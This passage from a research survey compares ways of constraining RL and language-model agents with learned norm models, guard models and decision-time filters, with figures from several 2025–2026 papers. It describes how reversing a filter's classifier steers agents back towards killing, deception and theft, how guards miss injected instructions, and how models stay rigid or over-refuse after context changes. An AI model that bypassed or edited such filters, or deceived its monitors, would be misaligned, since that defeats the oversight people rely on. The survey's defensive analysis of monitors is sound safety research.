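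Pandit and colleagues prove a general version. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\epsilon$ of the limit, and the agent earns at least as much reward as the best policy that fully complies. If rewards can be negative, the weight may have to be twice as large. In practice, they choose a moderate weight by experiment and don't calculate whether it satisfies the theorem. They also acknowledge that the method limits only the average cost, so individual answers can still be harmful.

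People compared the two chatbots' answers to 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new method won 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. The chatbots differed in both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. A more accurate cost model could explain most of the gain.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

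### Predicted collisions in robot training

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a learned cost to robot arms that act on camera images and written instructions. The robot practises inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see, so its mistakes cause no damage. A small network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, and the cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. Averaging over all steps would understate a brief danger. If 16 steps of a 200-step attempt have a probability of 1 and the rest have a probability of 0, the average over all steps is only 0.08, while the average of the highest 16 is 1.

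The training method is a constrained form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each instruction, the robot makes 16 imagined attempts. The algorithm measures how far each attempt's reward and cost lie from the group's averages, in standard deviations, and combines the two:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}$$

Attempts with a high $A_i$ become more likely. After each group, the multiplier rises if the average cost is above the limit of 0.2 and falls if it is below.

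In tests with obstacles near the target object, the robot completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method that trains without a video model. When the obstacles were further from the target, along the arm's path, the results were almost equal (49.62% and 49.50%).

The moving multiplier contributed little to this. On one task, keeping it fixed lowered collision-free success only from 48% to 46% and raised overall success from 60% to 68%. The starting value mattered much more. Collision-free success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier could fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a bad starting value could persist for most of the run.

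At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit. But in the tests with nearby obstacles, the robot completed the task but hit something in about 11% of attempts. *SafeDojo* notes that a predicted cost below the limit doesn't prove that the real cost is below it.

### A warning signal that barely moved the multiplier

A learned score can also influence the multiplier without being the cost itself. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests this in simulated driving, where the cost normally appears only after a crash. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description, to compare camera frames with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

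CLIP's scores entered training in two places. Matches with descriptions of good driving earned a small reward bonus, larger when CLIP distinguished clearly between good and bad. Matches with descriptions of danger went into the multiplier update, as an average over each training epoch of 20,000 steps:

$$\lambda \text{ rises if } (J_C - d) + 0.01\,(\bar{v} - 0.5) > 0$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average danger score and the limit $d$ is 25. The cost still came from the simulator. The table compares the standard Lagrangian method with the version that adds CLIP. An episode counts as a violation if its cost exceeds 25 and as a catastrophe if it exceeds 100.

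| Environment | Violations, standard | Violations, with CLIP | Catastrophes, standard | Catastrophes, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 18.0% | 38.7% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 32.8% | 36.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 39.2% | 26.0% | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 20.8% | 19.8% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP seemed to help on the Hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, and to hurt on Easy. The differences on Medium and Bullet are too small to distinguish from chance. The Hard result comes from ten training runs per method and the Easy result from only three. Repeating the Hard runs with the same settings changed the catastrophe rate by 8 percentage points, so the size of the improvement on Hard is uncertain.

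The multiplier can't have caused it. Tetteh and Fleming examined 8,572 epochs from 189 runs and found that the CLIP term never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and limit was typically about 15. When they recalculated the updates without the term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. In one racing environment, the term had the same effect as lowering the limit from 25 to about 24.999.

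A larger weight would have made the term matter, but it still wouldn't have worked as a warning. Averaging over an epoch discards the order of events, so even with a perfect warning signal, the multiplier responds the same way whether a high score came before a crash or after it. To discourage the action that leads to a crash, the score has to reach the agent at each step, for example through a cost critic.

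CLIP's scores were a poor warning in any case, since all of them tended to be lower just before a collision than at other times in the racing environment. The gain on Hard must therefore come from the reward bonus or from chance, and part of it may reflect cars that did less. With CLIP, 28.6% of Hard episodes had no cost and a very low return, compared with 5.2% without it. In the racing environment, no agent completed even the first stage of the course, and lower costs mostly meant the car had travelled less far.

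### What a biased norm model does to the limit

When a norm model supplies the costs, the limit applies to predicted violations. Suppose each action is flagged or not, a share $v$ of the agent's actions are real violations, and the model catches a share $\rho$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The limit then requires

$$\rho\,v + f\,(1-v) \le d$$

With a limit of 10%, a model that catches 60% of violations and raises no false alarms allows a true violation rate of almost 17%. This figure assumes that the agent's violations are no harder to catch than average. If the model catches every theft but no deception, the agent can deceive someone at every step without any of it counting toward the limit.

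False alarms also count toward the limit. If the model wrongly flags 11% of acceptable actions, even an agent that never violates a norm exceeds a limit of 10%. The multiplier then rises until the agent avoids harmless actions that the model flags. False alarms and misses can also cancel out in the average, so the total looks right even though the wrong actions are penalized.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) measured such a bias in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. Their agents learn in a simulator that predicts costs, such as the number of units a team loses in a StarCraft battle. The predictions were too low in 17 of 18 runs, and by about a third in the two tasks with a reported average. If a multiplier enforced a limit of 25 on predictions that are a third too low, the real cost would be about 37.

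They therefore update the multiplier using costs measured in the real environment and use the predictions only to teach the agent which actions to avoid. In one battle with a limit of zero losses, this raised the final multiplier from 0.22 to 0.54 and lowered the average number of units lost from 2.49 to 2.05 out of eight. With three runs each, a difference that small could be due to chance, and neither version met the limit. When they fixed the multiplier at 5, the agents avoided fighting and won no battles.

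For a norm model, people's verdicts on a random sample of the agent's actions would serve as the measured cost. The multiplier depends only on an average, so the sample can be fairly small. If the true violation rate is 10%, 400 verdicts estimate it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

Measured costs can correct predictions that are too low for all violations, but they can't correct a model that fails to recognise a particular violation. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which the multiplier grows without limit while the agent stays unsafe, because the agent can't learn from the predicted costs what to change. The outcome could be worse in the pharmacy. If the norm model predicted a cost of 0 for theft and 0.1 for paying, every reported theft would raise the multiplier and make paying less attractive.

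*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes costs that a model underestimates from harms that the cost omits. Human verdicts reveal the omitted harms only if the people judging know to look for them.

### Limits written in logic

A constraint can also be a logical formula instead of a limit on total cost. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its example is a home-care robot rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly. The robot should normally serve breakfast after the person's shower and give medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. An order of events with exceptions is easier to express as a formula than as a cost per step.

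The formulas can include probabilities, as in "with probability at least 0.95, the agent gets the medicine without stealing". The algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy that satisfies the formula. It improves the policy step by step and is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, so it may miss a better policy that also satisfies the formula.

Requiring a probability below 1 still permits some violations, as a limit on an average does, but a series of mild acts can't add up to a serious one, and a good deed can't offset a theft. Checking the formula requires knowing how likely each action is to lead to each state and which facts hold there. Somebody also has to write the norm down. A learned norm model could supply some of the facts, such as whether an action counts as stealing, but its mistakes would affect whether the agent satisfies the formula.

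## Should the norm model judge the action, the outcome or the plan?

A norm model can judge only what its input describes, whichever method a designer picks. For example, "I open the valve" describes an action but doesn't mention that there are people in the cellar it will flood. A report of the outcome would describe the flood, but it would come too late to save them. The table compares the main choices of input. In this section, a plan is what the agent intends to do, and a trajectory is the record of what it did.

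| Input | What it can detect | When the score is available | Methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action's wording | Acts that sound wrong in any setting | Before the action | All |
| Action and situation | Acts that are wrong, or acceptable, only here | Before the action | All |
| Action and predicted result | Harm from innocent-sounding acts, if the prediction is right | Before the action, after extra computation | Policy shaping, masks, shields, reranking |
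| Action and actual result | The same harm, without prediction errors | After the action | Reward penalty, cost with a limit |
| Plan | Harm from a combination of steps | Before the first step | Reranking of plans, guard models |
| Completed trajectory | The same, including what went differently from the plan | After the last step | Reward penalty, cost with a limit |

### The wording of an action

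CMPS, the policy-shaping method from 2021, used the shortest of these inputs. Its classifier received "I", the command and a full stop, so its only information about the situation was whatever the command mentioned. Such a score takes little enough computation to calculate for every option, but it depends on the wording, so another sentence about the same act may score differently.

Al Nahian and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave 50 crowdworkers a description of a place, a character's role and an action, and asked them to write how someone in that role would do it. For "Eat carrot", a worker might write "He ate the carrot but it was gross."

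In Superhero World, one of the three sets of descriptions reversed some of the classifier's labels. That alone made the GG-mix agent learn a mixture of peaceful and violent actions, whereas it preferred peaceful actions with the other two sets.

The classifier's scores suggest that a harmless action can score badly because of the words a crowdworker used to describe it. The worst-scoring description of "look" got a probability of 0.424 for non-normative behaviour, while the worst-scoring description of "shoot robbers" got only 0.310. Al Nahian and colleagues noticed that the crowdworkers had added charged words to vague commands such as "go", "wait" and "look".

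A designer can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several paraphrases. Suppose three descriptions of one act score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the norm model flags anything above 0.5. If it scores one description chosen at random, it flags the act a third of the time. If it uses the average, 0.4, the act always passes. Averaging doesn't help when every paraphrase leaves out the same fact, such as a fire in the building.

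### Adding the situation

GALAD's norm model, Delphi, took the two latest descriptions of the game world as input along with each command. Delphi is also much larger than the CMPS classifier, so GALAD's better results don't show how much the extra text contributed.

The crowdworker study by Ammanabrolu and colleagues gives some idea of how much the situation changes people's judgements. The original labels in Jiminy Cricket did not depend on earlier events in the game, while the crowdworkers had read the 15 preceding turns.

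Their judgement of good or bad matched the original label 67% of the time. Agreement fell to 50% when they also had to match on who was affected, and to 24% when they had to match on severity as well.

Missing context doesn't explain all of this, because the workers also often disagreed with one another after reading the same turns. Any two of them agreed on good or bad 83% of the time, but on the complete label only 35% of the time, which is not far above the 24% match. The gap is wider for good or bad (67% against 83%), and context probably explains part of it. But the study can't show how much, because the original annotators were trained students following a rubric, and it didn't test crowdworkers without the preceding turns.

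A change in the situation can change which answer is right. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from PacifAIst, a benchmark about AI systems whose goals conflict with human safety. They added a short update to each dilemma that made the previously safe option harmful and another option correct. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original correctly chose the same option after the update.

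Across 12 models, this happened in 32.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% on similar pairs of everyday commonsense questions. A model's accuracy on the original questions poorly predicted how often it happened. In dilemmas about scarce resources, every model got more than 90% of the originals right, yet the share of answers that wrongly stayed the same ranged from 14% for Qwen3-32B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

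The models had usually understood the update. Choi and Kwon examined 121 explanations of wrong answers from 11 models, and ten of the models mentioned the new facts every time. In 76% of the explanations, the model refused that kind of action whatever the circumstances. So a language model used as the norm model may receive the relevant context and still apply the usual rule.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem, treating the update as possible manipulation in 67% of its explanations, compared with 3% for the other capable models. Some suspicion is sensible in an agent that reads text from strangers, since an attacker could write that stealing is fine today. Choi and Kwon point out that they tested only for too much rigidity, and that a model that accepts updates more readily may also be easier to manipulate.

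They then built 24 cases for guard models, in which the new facts come from sensors and monitoring software. In one, a background process is writing heavily to a file server at the time of a scheduled compression job, so the right response is to log it and wait for staff. Then a monitor shows that the process has altered more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds and is adding ".locked" to their names. Waiting would now let an attacker encrypt the server, so the agent should stop the process.

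| Guard | Harmful waiting and similar errors caught | Correct interventions allowed | Openly destructive actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns, action only | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama Guard 4, action only | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 3 of 6 |
| Language model with a fixed policy, action only | 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| Same language model, action and current state | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 |

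A fixed guard that reads only the action can't do well here, however accurate it is elsewhere. "Log it and wait" is right in the ordinary situation and wrong in the changed one, but the guard gives it the same verdict in both, so it is right exactly half the time. To catch all 24 errors, it would also have to raise 24 false alarms in the ordinary situations.

Choi and Kwon note that the perfect score in the last row is an upper limit, because the judge received the readings that settled each case. In a real system, someone has to decide which readings to send. When they used a different language model as the judge, it also caught all 24 errors but blocked one correct intervention.

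In the medicine errand, adding the situation to the norm model's input could correct the false alarm on the emergency cabinet. If the input also included the fact that the patient had collapsed, the score for breaking the glass might drop from 0.6 to 0.1. The agent would then choose the cabinet under a reward penalty, policy shaping or a mask, without any change to these methods.

### Judging the result

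To judge a result before the agent acts, a system has to predict it. One way is to have a world model list the possible results, and then average their norm scores:

$$\hat{n}(s,a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid s,a)\; n(a,o)$$

Here $p(o \mid s,a)$ is the predicted probability of result $o$, and $n(a,o)$ is the norm score for a text describing both the action and the result.

Averaging the scores of possible outcomes can allow an action that has a small chance of disaster. Suppose opening the valve has a 10% chance of flooding an occupied cellar, an outcome that scores 0.95, and the outcome otherwise scores 0.05. The average is 0.14, well below a threshold of 0.5. The designer could instead use the score of the worst outcome that has at least a 5% probability. That score is 0.95, so the action is blocked. However, this rule also blocks many ordinary activities that have a small chance of a bad accident.

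Errors in the two models combine. If the world model predicts 70% of floods and the norm model flags 90% of the predicted floods, the system catches 63% of all floods. That is far better than judging the action "I open the valve" alone. Shields that look ahead have the same problem over many steps.

A guard built on a language model can make the prediction itself. Zheng and colleagues prompt their guard model, StepGuard, to explain before giving a verdict what would happen if the agent carried out the action, including which data, money, accounts and people it would affect.

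The norm model's input still needs to include how the result came about. If the input were only "the agent has the medicine", the model could not detect that the agent stole it.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried a simpler way to bring in consequences, called utility shaping. They replaced the classifier in CMPS with a RoBERTa model trained on the utilitarian part of the ETHICS dataset, which estimates how pleasant a described scenario is. The agent avoided any action whose estimated pleasantness fell below a threshold. This changes the standard of judgement, but the model still doesn't predict anything that the text leaves out.

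Utility shaping allowed more immoral behaviour overall than CMPS (an Immorality of 2.44 against 1.90), although the agent got slightly further in the games (3.96% against 3.64%). Utility shaping did better on the most serious acts, such as killing, where Immorality fell from 0.054 to 0.040. The paper reports this as a 34% reduction, but the drop of 0.014 is only 26% of 0.054. Dividing by 0.040 instead gives about 35%, so this figure probably contains the same error as the paper's figure for CMPS.

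The difference may also be less reliable than it looks. Each act of the most serious kind adds 3 to Immorality, so these figures correspond to one such act in about 56 episodes for CMPS and one in 75 for utility shaping. Over the last 50 episodes of 125 runs, that is roughly 113 and 83 acts respectively. Agents tend to repeat learned behaviour across episodes, so one or two games could account for the whole gap. A model of pleasantness may well recognise killing better, since it learns from degrees of suffering as well as from the distinction between right and wrong, but this result is weak evidence of that.

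### Judging several steps together

Li and colleagues object that policy shaping ignores the later violations an action causes or prevents. As a result, it can steer the agent away from a minor violation and into a situation where only worse actions remain. Their example is a self-driving car that has to break a traffic rule to avoid an accident.

Suppose the agent reaches the pharmacy just before closing time. It can jump the queue and pay, or wait its turn. If it waits, the shop closes, and its only remaining commands are to break the door and then take the medicine.

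| Step | Jump the queue | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jump the queue: 0.6 | Wait in line: 0.1 |
| 2 | Pay: 0.1 | Break the door: 0.7 |
| 3 | | Take the medicine: 0.9 |
| Total | **0.7** | **1.7** |

With a threshold of 0.5, CMPS penalises jumping the queue, so the agent waits. Once the shop has closed, CMPS penalises every remaining command equally, so the agent breaks in and steals. An agent with a cost critic would jump the queue, because the total cost of doing so is lower than that of waiting and then stealing.

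The argument depends on the agent having no decent way out. If "go home" is on the list and scores 0, the agent waits, finds the shop closed and leaves, for a total of 0.1. In that case, judging single steps costs the patient the medicine but doesn't lead to a burglary. (Going home might deserve a high score too, if the patient is in danger, but a norm model that reads only those two words won't know that.)

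It also depends on a good forecast. Let $q$ be the probability that the shop closes before the agent's turn. The expected total for waiting is

$$0.1 + q\,(0.7+0.9) + (1-q)\,0.1 = 0.2 + 1.5\,q$$

Jumping the queue has a total of 0.7, so it is better only if $q$ is above one third. If $q is really 10% but the critic predicts 40%, the agent jumps the queue even though that is the worse choice.

Li and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether this happens in practice, because they didn't report whether their constrained agent ever accepted a small violation to avoid larger ones. They acknowledge that a high fixed penalty suits designers who want no immoral behaviour at all, but argue that this goal is often unrealistic.

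### Acts that should not be traded off

Adding up violations makes them interchangeable. Li and colleagues count every immoral act as 1, so one murder ranks as better than two thefts. Weighting acts by severity would fix that case, but enough thefts would still add up to as much as one murder.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they prevent more acts of the same kind. On this view, an agent shouldn't kill one person now even if it expects that it would otherwise kill two later. The later killings would also be its own choices, and it can refuse them when the time comes. Adding up a plan's violations treats the agent's future conduct as a fact outside its control.

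Even someone who thinks only consequences count has a practical reason to take this seriously. The present violation is certain, but the later ones are predicted by a model that makes mistakes. An agent allowed to do serious harm whenever it predicts worse harm otherwise will sometimes do so because of a bad prediction.

The opposite danger is rigidity, which Choi and Kwon measured. They used only cases where, in their view, focusing on consequences and focusing on rules lead to the same answer, such as stopping a robot arm that is about to hit a worker. But they concede that some of the refusals they counted as failures could seem principled to a reader who puts rules first.

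A designer can combine the two approaches by banning the gravest acts outright and adding up the costs of the rest. For example, a mask could remove any action that would seriously injure someone, while a cost critic weighs queue-jumping against trespassing. The ban would need its own classifier for grave acts, because a norm score of 0.9 may measure confidence that an act is wrong rather than how grave it is.

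### Guards for steps and guards for trajectories

Guard models for language model agents differ in the same way. A step-level guard reads the history and judges the next action, while a trajectory-level guard judges the whole run. Zheng and colleagues tested guards on three benchmarks of completed trajectories and two of single steps. The table gives average accuracy.

| Guard | Trajectories | Single steps |
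|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no guard training | 70.5% | 79.3% |

A model that is better at judging whole trajectories can be worse at judging single steps. AgentDoG, which is built on Qwen3-4B, beats it on trajectories but does far worse on single steps. In a separate breakdown, AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe examples but passed only 26.5% of safe ones, likely because it reacts to a danger anywhere in the history, even when the agent's next action is a sensible response to it.

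StepGuard can judge both partly completed and whole runs because it is trained on both. Adding labels for partly completed runs, while keeping the total number of examples the same, raised its accuracy on whole runs from 80.4% to 83.8% early in training. Learning where a run goes wrong seems to help a guard judge the whole run.

Zheng and colleagues then read through all 575 of StepGuard's errors. There were 268 missed violations, with these main causes:

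| Cause of the missed violation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent not recognised | 53 | 19.8% |
| Misunderstood tool, or malicious use of one | 47 | 17.5% |
| Breach of authorisation or privacy | 47 | 17.5% |
| Risk that builds up over several steps | 47 | 17.5% |
| Injected instructions that depend on context | 44 | 16.4% |
| Harmful misinformation or content | 18 | 6.7% |
| Other | 12 | 4.5% |

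StepGuard probably made the 47 multi-step errors because it has difficulty connecting the steps. Seeing only one step at a time can't be the main cause. The sizes of the benchmarks and StepGuard's accuracy on each imply that roughly three-quarters of all its errors occurred on completed trajectories, where it could read every step. It also reads the history when it judges a single action.

The 307 false alarms look more like the problem with wording. In 134 of them, StepGuard flagged a legitimate use of a sensitive tool, and in another 79 the agent had safely handled a suspicious situation.

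A full trajectory can also help a guard work out which rules apply. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that an action may be fine in a personal workspace but need approval in a shared one. Their guard reads the trajectory and a list of short policy descriptions, selects up to five policies, and reads the detailed requirements for each before giving a verdict.

On six benchmarks, RePolicy averaged an F1 of 88.2 for detecting unsafe runs, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.7 for AgentDoG. A version trained without policy selection scored 85.8, so choosing the rules accounts for some of the gain. A guard can do well on one of the six benchmarks by flagging everything, because that benchmark contains only unsafe runs.

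Jiang and colleagues tested the guard on recorded trajectories. A verdict on a recorded trajectory can help train the agent or alert a person, but it comes too late to prevent the violation. For a guard to judge earlier, the agent has to write out its plan, as the guard Safiron requires. But a plan doesn't include what the tools will return, so the guard can't check for an attacker's instructions on a web page the agent hasn't opened yet.

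### Assigning blame to single steps

A trajectory's score doesn't show which step was at fault, and a learning agent needs to know what to change. The simplest solution is to give every step in a run the same penalty and average each action's penalties over many runs. Suppose an agent walks to the counter in all 100 runs and steals in 20, and a run scores 0.9 if it includes a theft and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is then 0.9 for stealing and 0.18 for walking. With enough runs the theft stands out, but the agent has to steal many times first.

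A guard can instead name the faulty step. StepGuard is prompted to identify the first or main unsafe action in a trajectory. Its training data suits this task because the program that generated the data discarded any planned run that didn't have exactly one step where the danger begins. Harm that arises from several innocent steps has no such step, which may be one reason StepGuard struggles with it.

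Another option is to score the run after every step and blame each step for the increase. If $\tau_{1:t}$ is the run up to step $t$, the blame for that step is

$$b_t = n(\tau_{1:t}) - n(\tau_{1:t-1})$$

If an empty run scores 0, the blame for all the steps adds up to the score of the whole run. Suppose an agent opens a patient's record to check a dose and then posts the details in a public forum. The score is 0.1 after the first step and 0.9 after the second, so opening the record gets a blame of 0.1 and posting the details gets 0.8. This division is sensible because the agent had a good reason to open the record, and a guard could still have blocked the post.

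The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a step's contribution over every possible order of the steps. If posting without seeing the record would also score 0.1, each step gets 0.45. That would teach the agent to avoid patient records, even when it needs them. The method also requires a score for every subset of steps, so a run of 20 steps needs more than a million scores.

Blaming each step for how much it raises the score fails in the closing-time example. After the agent has waited in line, the run still scores only 0.1, and all the remaining blame falls on breaking in and stealing. The norm model could assign some of that blame to waiting only if it had information that the shop was about to close.

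## Should the norm model act in training or only at decision time?

A norm model can run while the agent learns, while the trained agent acts, or both. Reward penalties and costs with a limit work only in training, because they change what the agent learns from. Masks, reranking and lowered action values also work on a trained agent.

Training with a norm model can produce a policy that avoids theft on its own. If the norm model acts only at decision time, the policy still selects theft and depends on a filter to block it. Here, a filter is any norm-based adjustment between the policy and the environment.

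### What stays in the agent

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured how training affects an agent's later behavior in the dungeon game Craftax. An agent trained for game reward alone killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of test episodes. A second agent, which lost 10 points for each such killing during training, did so in only about 1%, even though the detector used in the tests only counted killings and did not prevent them. The second agent's average score was 31.8, compared with 37.1 for the first. Exact code produced the training signal, so a learned norm model would probably do worse. Singh and colleagues remark that a shield, by contrast, leaves safety "in the machinery rather than the agent".

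Running a norm model during training doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the norm. If the model lowers action values only when the agent chooses an action, as CMPS appears to do, the learned value of theft stays at 8, so the agent will steal once the norm model is off.

### MACHIAVELLI's artificial conscience

Pan and colleagues, who created the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023, also built an agent with what they called an artificial conscience. For each action on the menu, a DeBERTa language model predicts three scores: immorality, harm to other characters' well-being, and power-seeking. Each score above its threshold lowers the action value by a set amount:

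$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathbf{1}[\,f_k(s,a) > \tau_k\,]$$

Here $f_k$ is one of the three scores, $\tau_k$ its threshold and $\lambda_k$ its weight. The rule is the same as in CMPS but covers three kinds of harm. Mujtaba and colleagues, who retrained this agent for their own comparison, say the penalty acts during training. They don't specify whether it stayed on in the test games, so the agent's good conduct may not come entirely from what it learned.

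### Mixing two policies at decision time

For their own method, Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of ten test games, using only task reward. They chose the games that best covered the kinds of misconduct. They also trained 15 ModernBERT classifiers on other games: ten for ethical violations, four for kinds of power and one for disutility. They then kept the agents' weights fixed and had each agent play ten times per setting.

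At each step, the method turns the classifier's raw outputs into a second policy that favours actions unlikely to involve the targeted violation. The agent then draws its action from a weighted average of the two policies:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the agent acts as trained, and with $\alpha = 1$ the classifier alone determines the action. The table applies the formula to the medicine errand, using norm scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6.

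| Option | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the medicine from the counter | 67% | 34% | 14% | 1% |
| B: wait and pay | 9% | 51% | 75% | 92% |
| C: break the emergency cabinet | 24% | 16% | 10% | 7% |

Averaging two policies has the same effect as tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which policy chooses. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy trained only on reward still makes half the choices, so the probability of theft can't fall below 33%, however confident the classifier is. Over five such errands, the agent would have about an 87% chance of stealing at least once.

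The classifier makes the other half of the choices and has no information about the task, so it chooses almost at random in a scene where no option is wrong. The artificial conscience does not change the agent's preferences in such a scene unless it mistakenly flags an option as wrong.

### How much score the agents gave up

Points in the table are a percentage of those available in each game. For violations, 100 is the level of random play and lower is better.

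| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Task reward only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 162 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 | 102 | 98 |
| Mixed policy, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 104 | 92 |
| Mixed policy, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 50 | 65 |
| Oracle labels | 13.1 | 82.3 | 30 | 34 |

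In the published version of the paper (AAAI 2026), Mujtaba and colleagues describe these results as evidence of "superior alignment". The claim holds for the violation the designer targets. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixed policy scored lower than the conscience on each of the ten kinds of violation, with an average of 89 against 109.

But those ten results come from ten agents, each steered away from one kind of violation, while the conscience is a single agent steered away from all of them. When the researchers targeted two kinds at once at $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores for deception and for physical and non-physical harm ranged from 88 to 100, compared with 79 to 89 when they targeted one at a time.

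The conscience looks much better on total violations. It removed about 91% of the excess over random play and lost 7% of the points. The mixed policy at $\alpha = 0.2$ had almost the same total but lost 35% of the points. Switching from the conscience to the mixed policy at $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers total violations by less than 6 points and lowers the score by 12 points.

Some of the fall in violations may reflect random play. At $\alpha = 0.5$, both the violations and the game score are close to a random player's, and the researchers didn't test a version that mixed the trained policy with random choices. Random choices couldn't explain violation scores well below 100, such as 50 for killing at $\alpha = 1$, so the classifiers clearly steer the agent to some extent.

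Better classifiers alone wouldn't recover the lost points. The oracle agent had the correct labels but scored only 13.1, because it too chose actions without regard to the task. Some scenes also require a violation to make progress.

The comparison doesn't isolate timing either, because the two methods combine the scores differently. A fairer test would subtract the conscience's penalty from the trained agent's action values. That might keep far more of the score than averaging the policies does.

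### Adding the filter to the trained conscience

Mujtaba and colleagues also applied the mixed policy to agents trained with the conscience. At $\alpha = 0.2$, points fell from 27.65 to 18.3, while total violations fell only from 105.7 to 104.0. In the targeted results, killing fell from 102 to 90, but deception stayed at 98.

The filter improved these agents less than it improved those trained on task reward alone. The researchers suggest that the earlier training had changed the agents' action probabilities. A simpler reason is that the conscience had already removed most of the violations the filter could have prevented. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the two kinds of agent had almost identical results, about 13 points and 96.4 for total violations, because the classifier was choosing four actions in five.

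This is weak evidence against using both methods, since the filter interfered even when the agent was already behaving well. A filter that acts only on flagged actions would interfere less often with an agent that rarely proposes them.

### Steering a trained agent back towards violations

Reversing the sign of the same classifiers' outputs makes the second policy favour violations, which can push an agent towards misconduct without retraining. Mujtaba and colleagues did this to the conscience-trained agents at $\alpha = 0.8$, one violation at a time.

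| Violation | With conscience | Same agent, steered towards it | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 102 | 163 | 162 |
| Deception | 98 | 162 | 142 |
| Intending harm | 114 | 164 | 172 |
| Stealing | 105 | 137 | 134 |
| Unfairness | 121 | 108 | 172 |

Steering raised violations for killing, deception and stealing back to or above the level of an agent without a conscience. Unfairness violations fell, and the unfairness classifier was the least accurate of the ten.

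Training with the conscience gave no visible protection. Agents trained on task reward alone and steered in the same way reached 159 for deception and 137 for stealing, about the same as the conscience-trained agents. This isn't surprising when a hostile classifier makes 80% of the choices. The steering doesn't change the trained weights, so the agent returns to its earlier behavior once someone removes the filter.

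Mujtaba and colleagues present reversal as useful when the trained norm was wrong or doesn't suit a new setting. It also means that whoever controls the step between the policy and the environment has the final say over the agent's conduct, rather than the developer who trained it. That could be the company running the agent or an intruder who can change one setting. The filter's settings therefore need at least as much protection as the agent's weights, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

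*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) raises the opposite worry, arguing that even a well-trained model can fail in unfamiliar situations and that training alone leaves nothing to stop the resulting action. A filter can stop it, but only if neither the agent nor an attacker can bypass the filter.

### When the trained norm didn't scale

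Three of the same researchers and a new colleague compared the two timings again in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an attacker and a defender on a computer network. The defender's task reward ignores certain servers that matter for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula scores how well each action protects those servers, so the experiment tests the timing of a signal but not a learned model of people's judgements.

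One defender received a bonus for protective actions during training. Others mixed a protective policy with the ordinary one at decision time, as in MACHIAVELLI. The adaptive version gave the protective policy full control while a relevant server was under attack and no control otherwise. The table shows the results for confidentiality. "Protective" is the share of steps with a protective action, and rewards closer to zero are better.

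| Defender | 16 machines: protective | Reward | 61 machines: protective | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0% | −588 | 0% | −2,358 |
| Bonus in training | 90% | −723 | 6% | −4,028 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 50% | −4,560 |
| Protective policy only | 100% | −3,648 | 100% | −16,992 |
| Adaptive | 52% | −970 | 52% | −4,332 |

Training was clearly the better option on the small network, but on the large one the trained defender almost stopped choosing protective actions. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare, relative to the task reward, for the defender to learn from.

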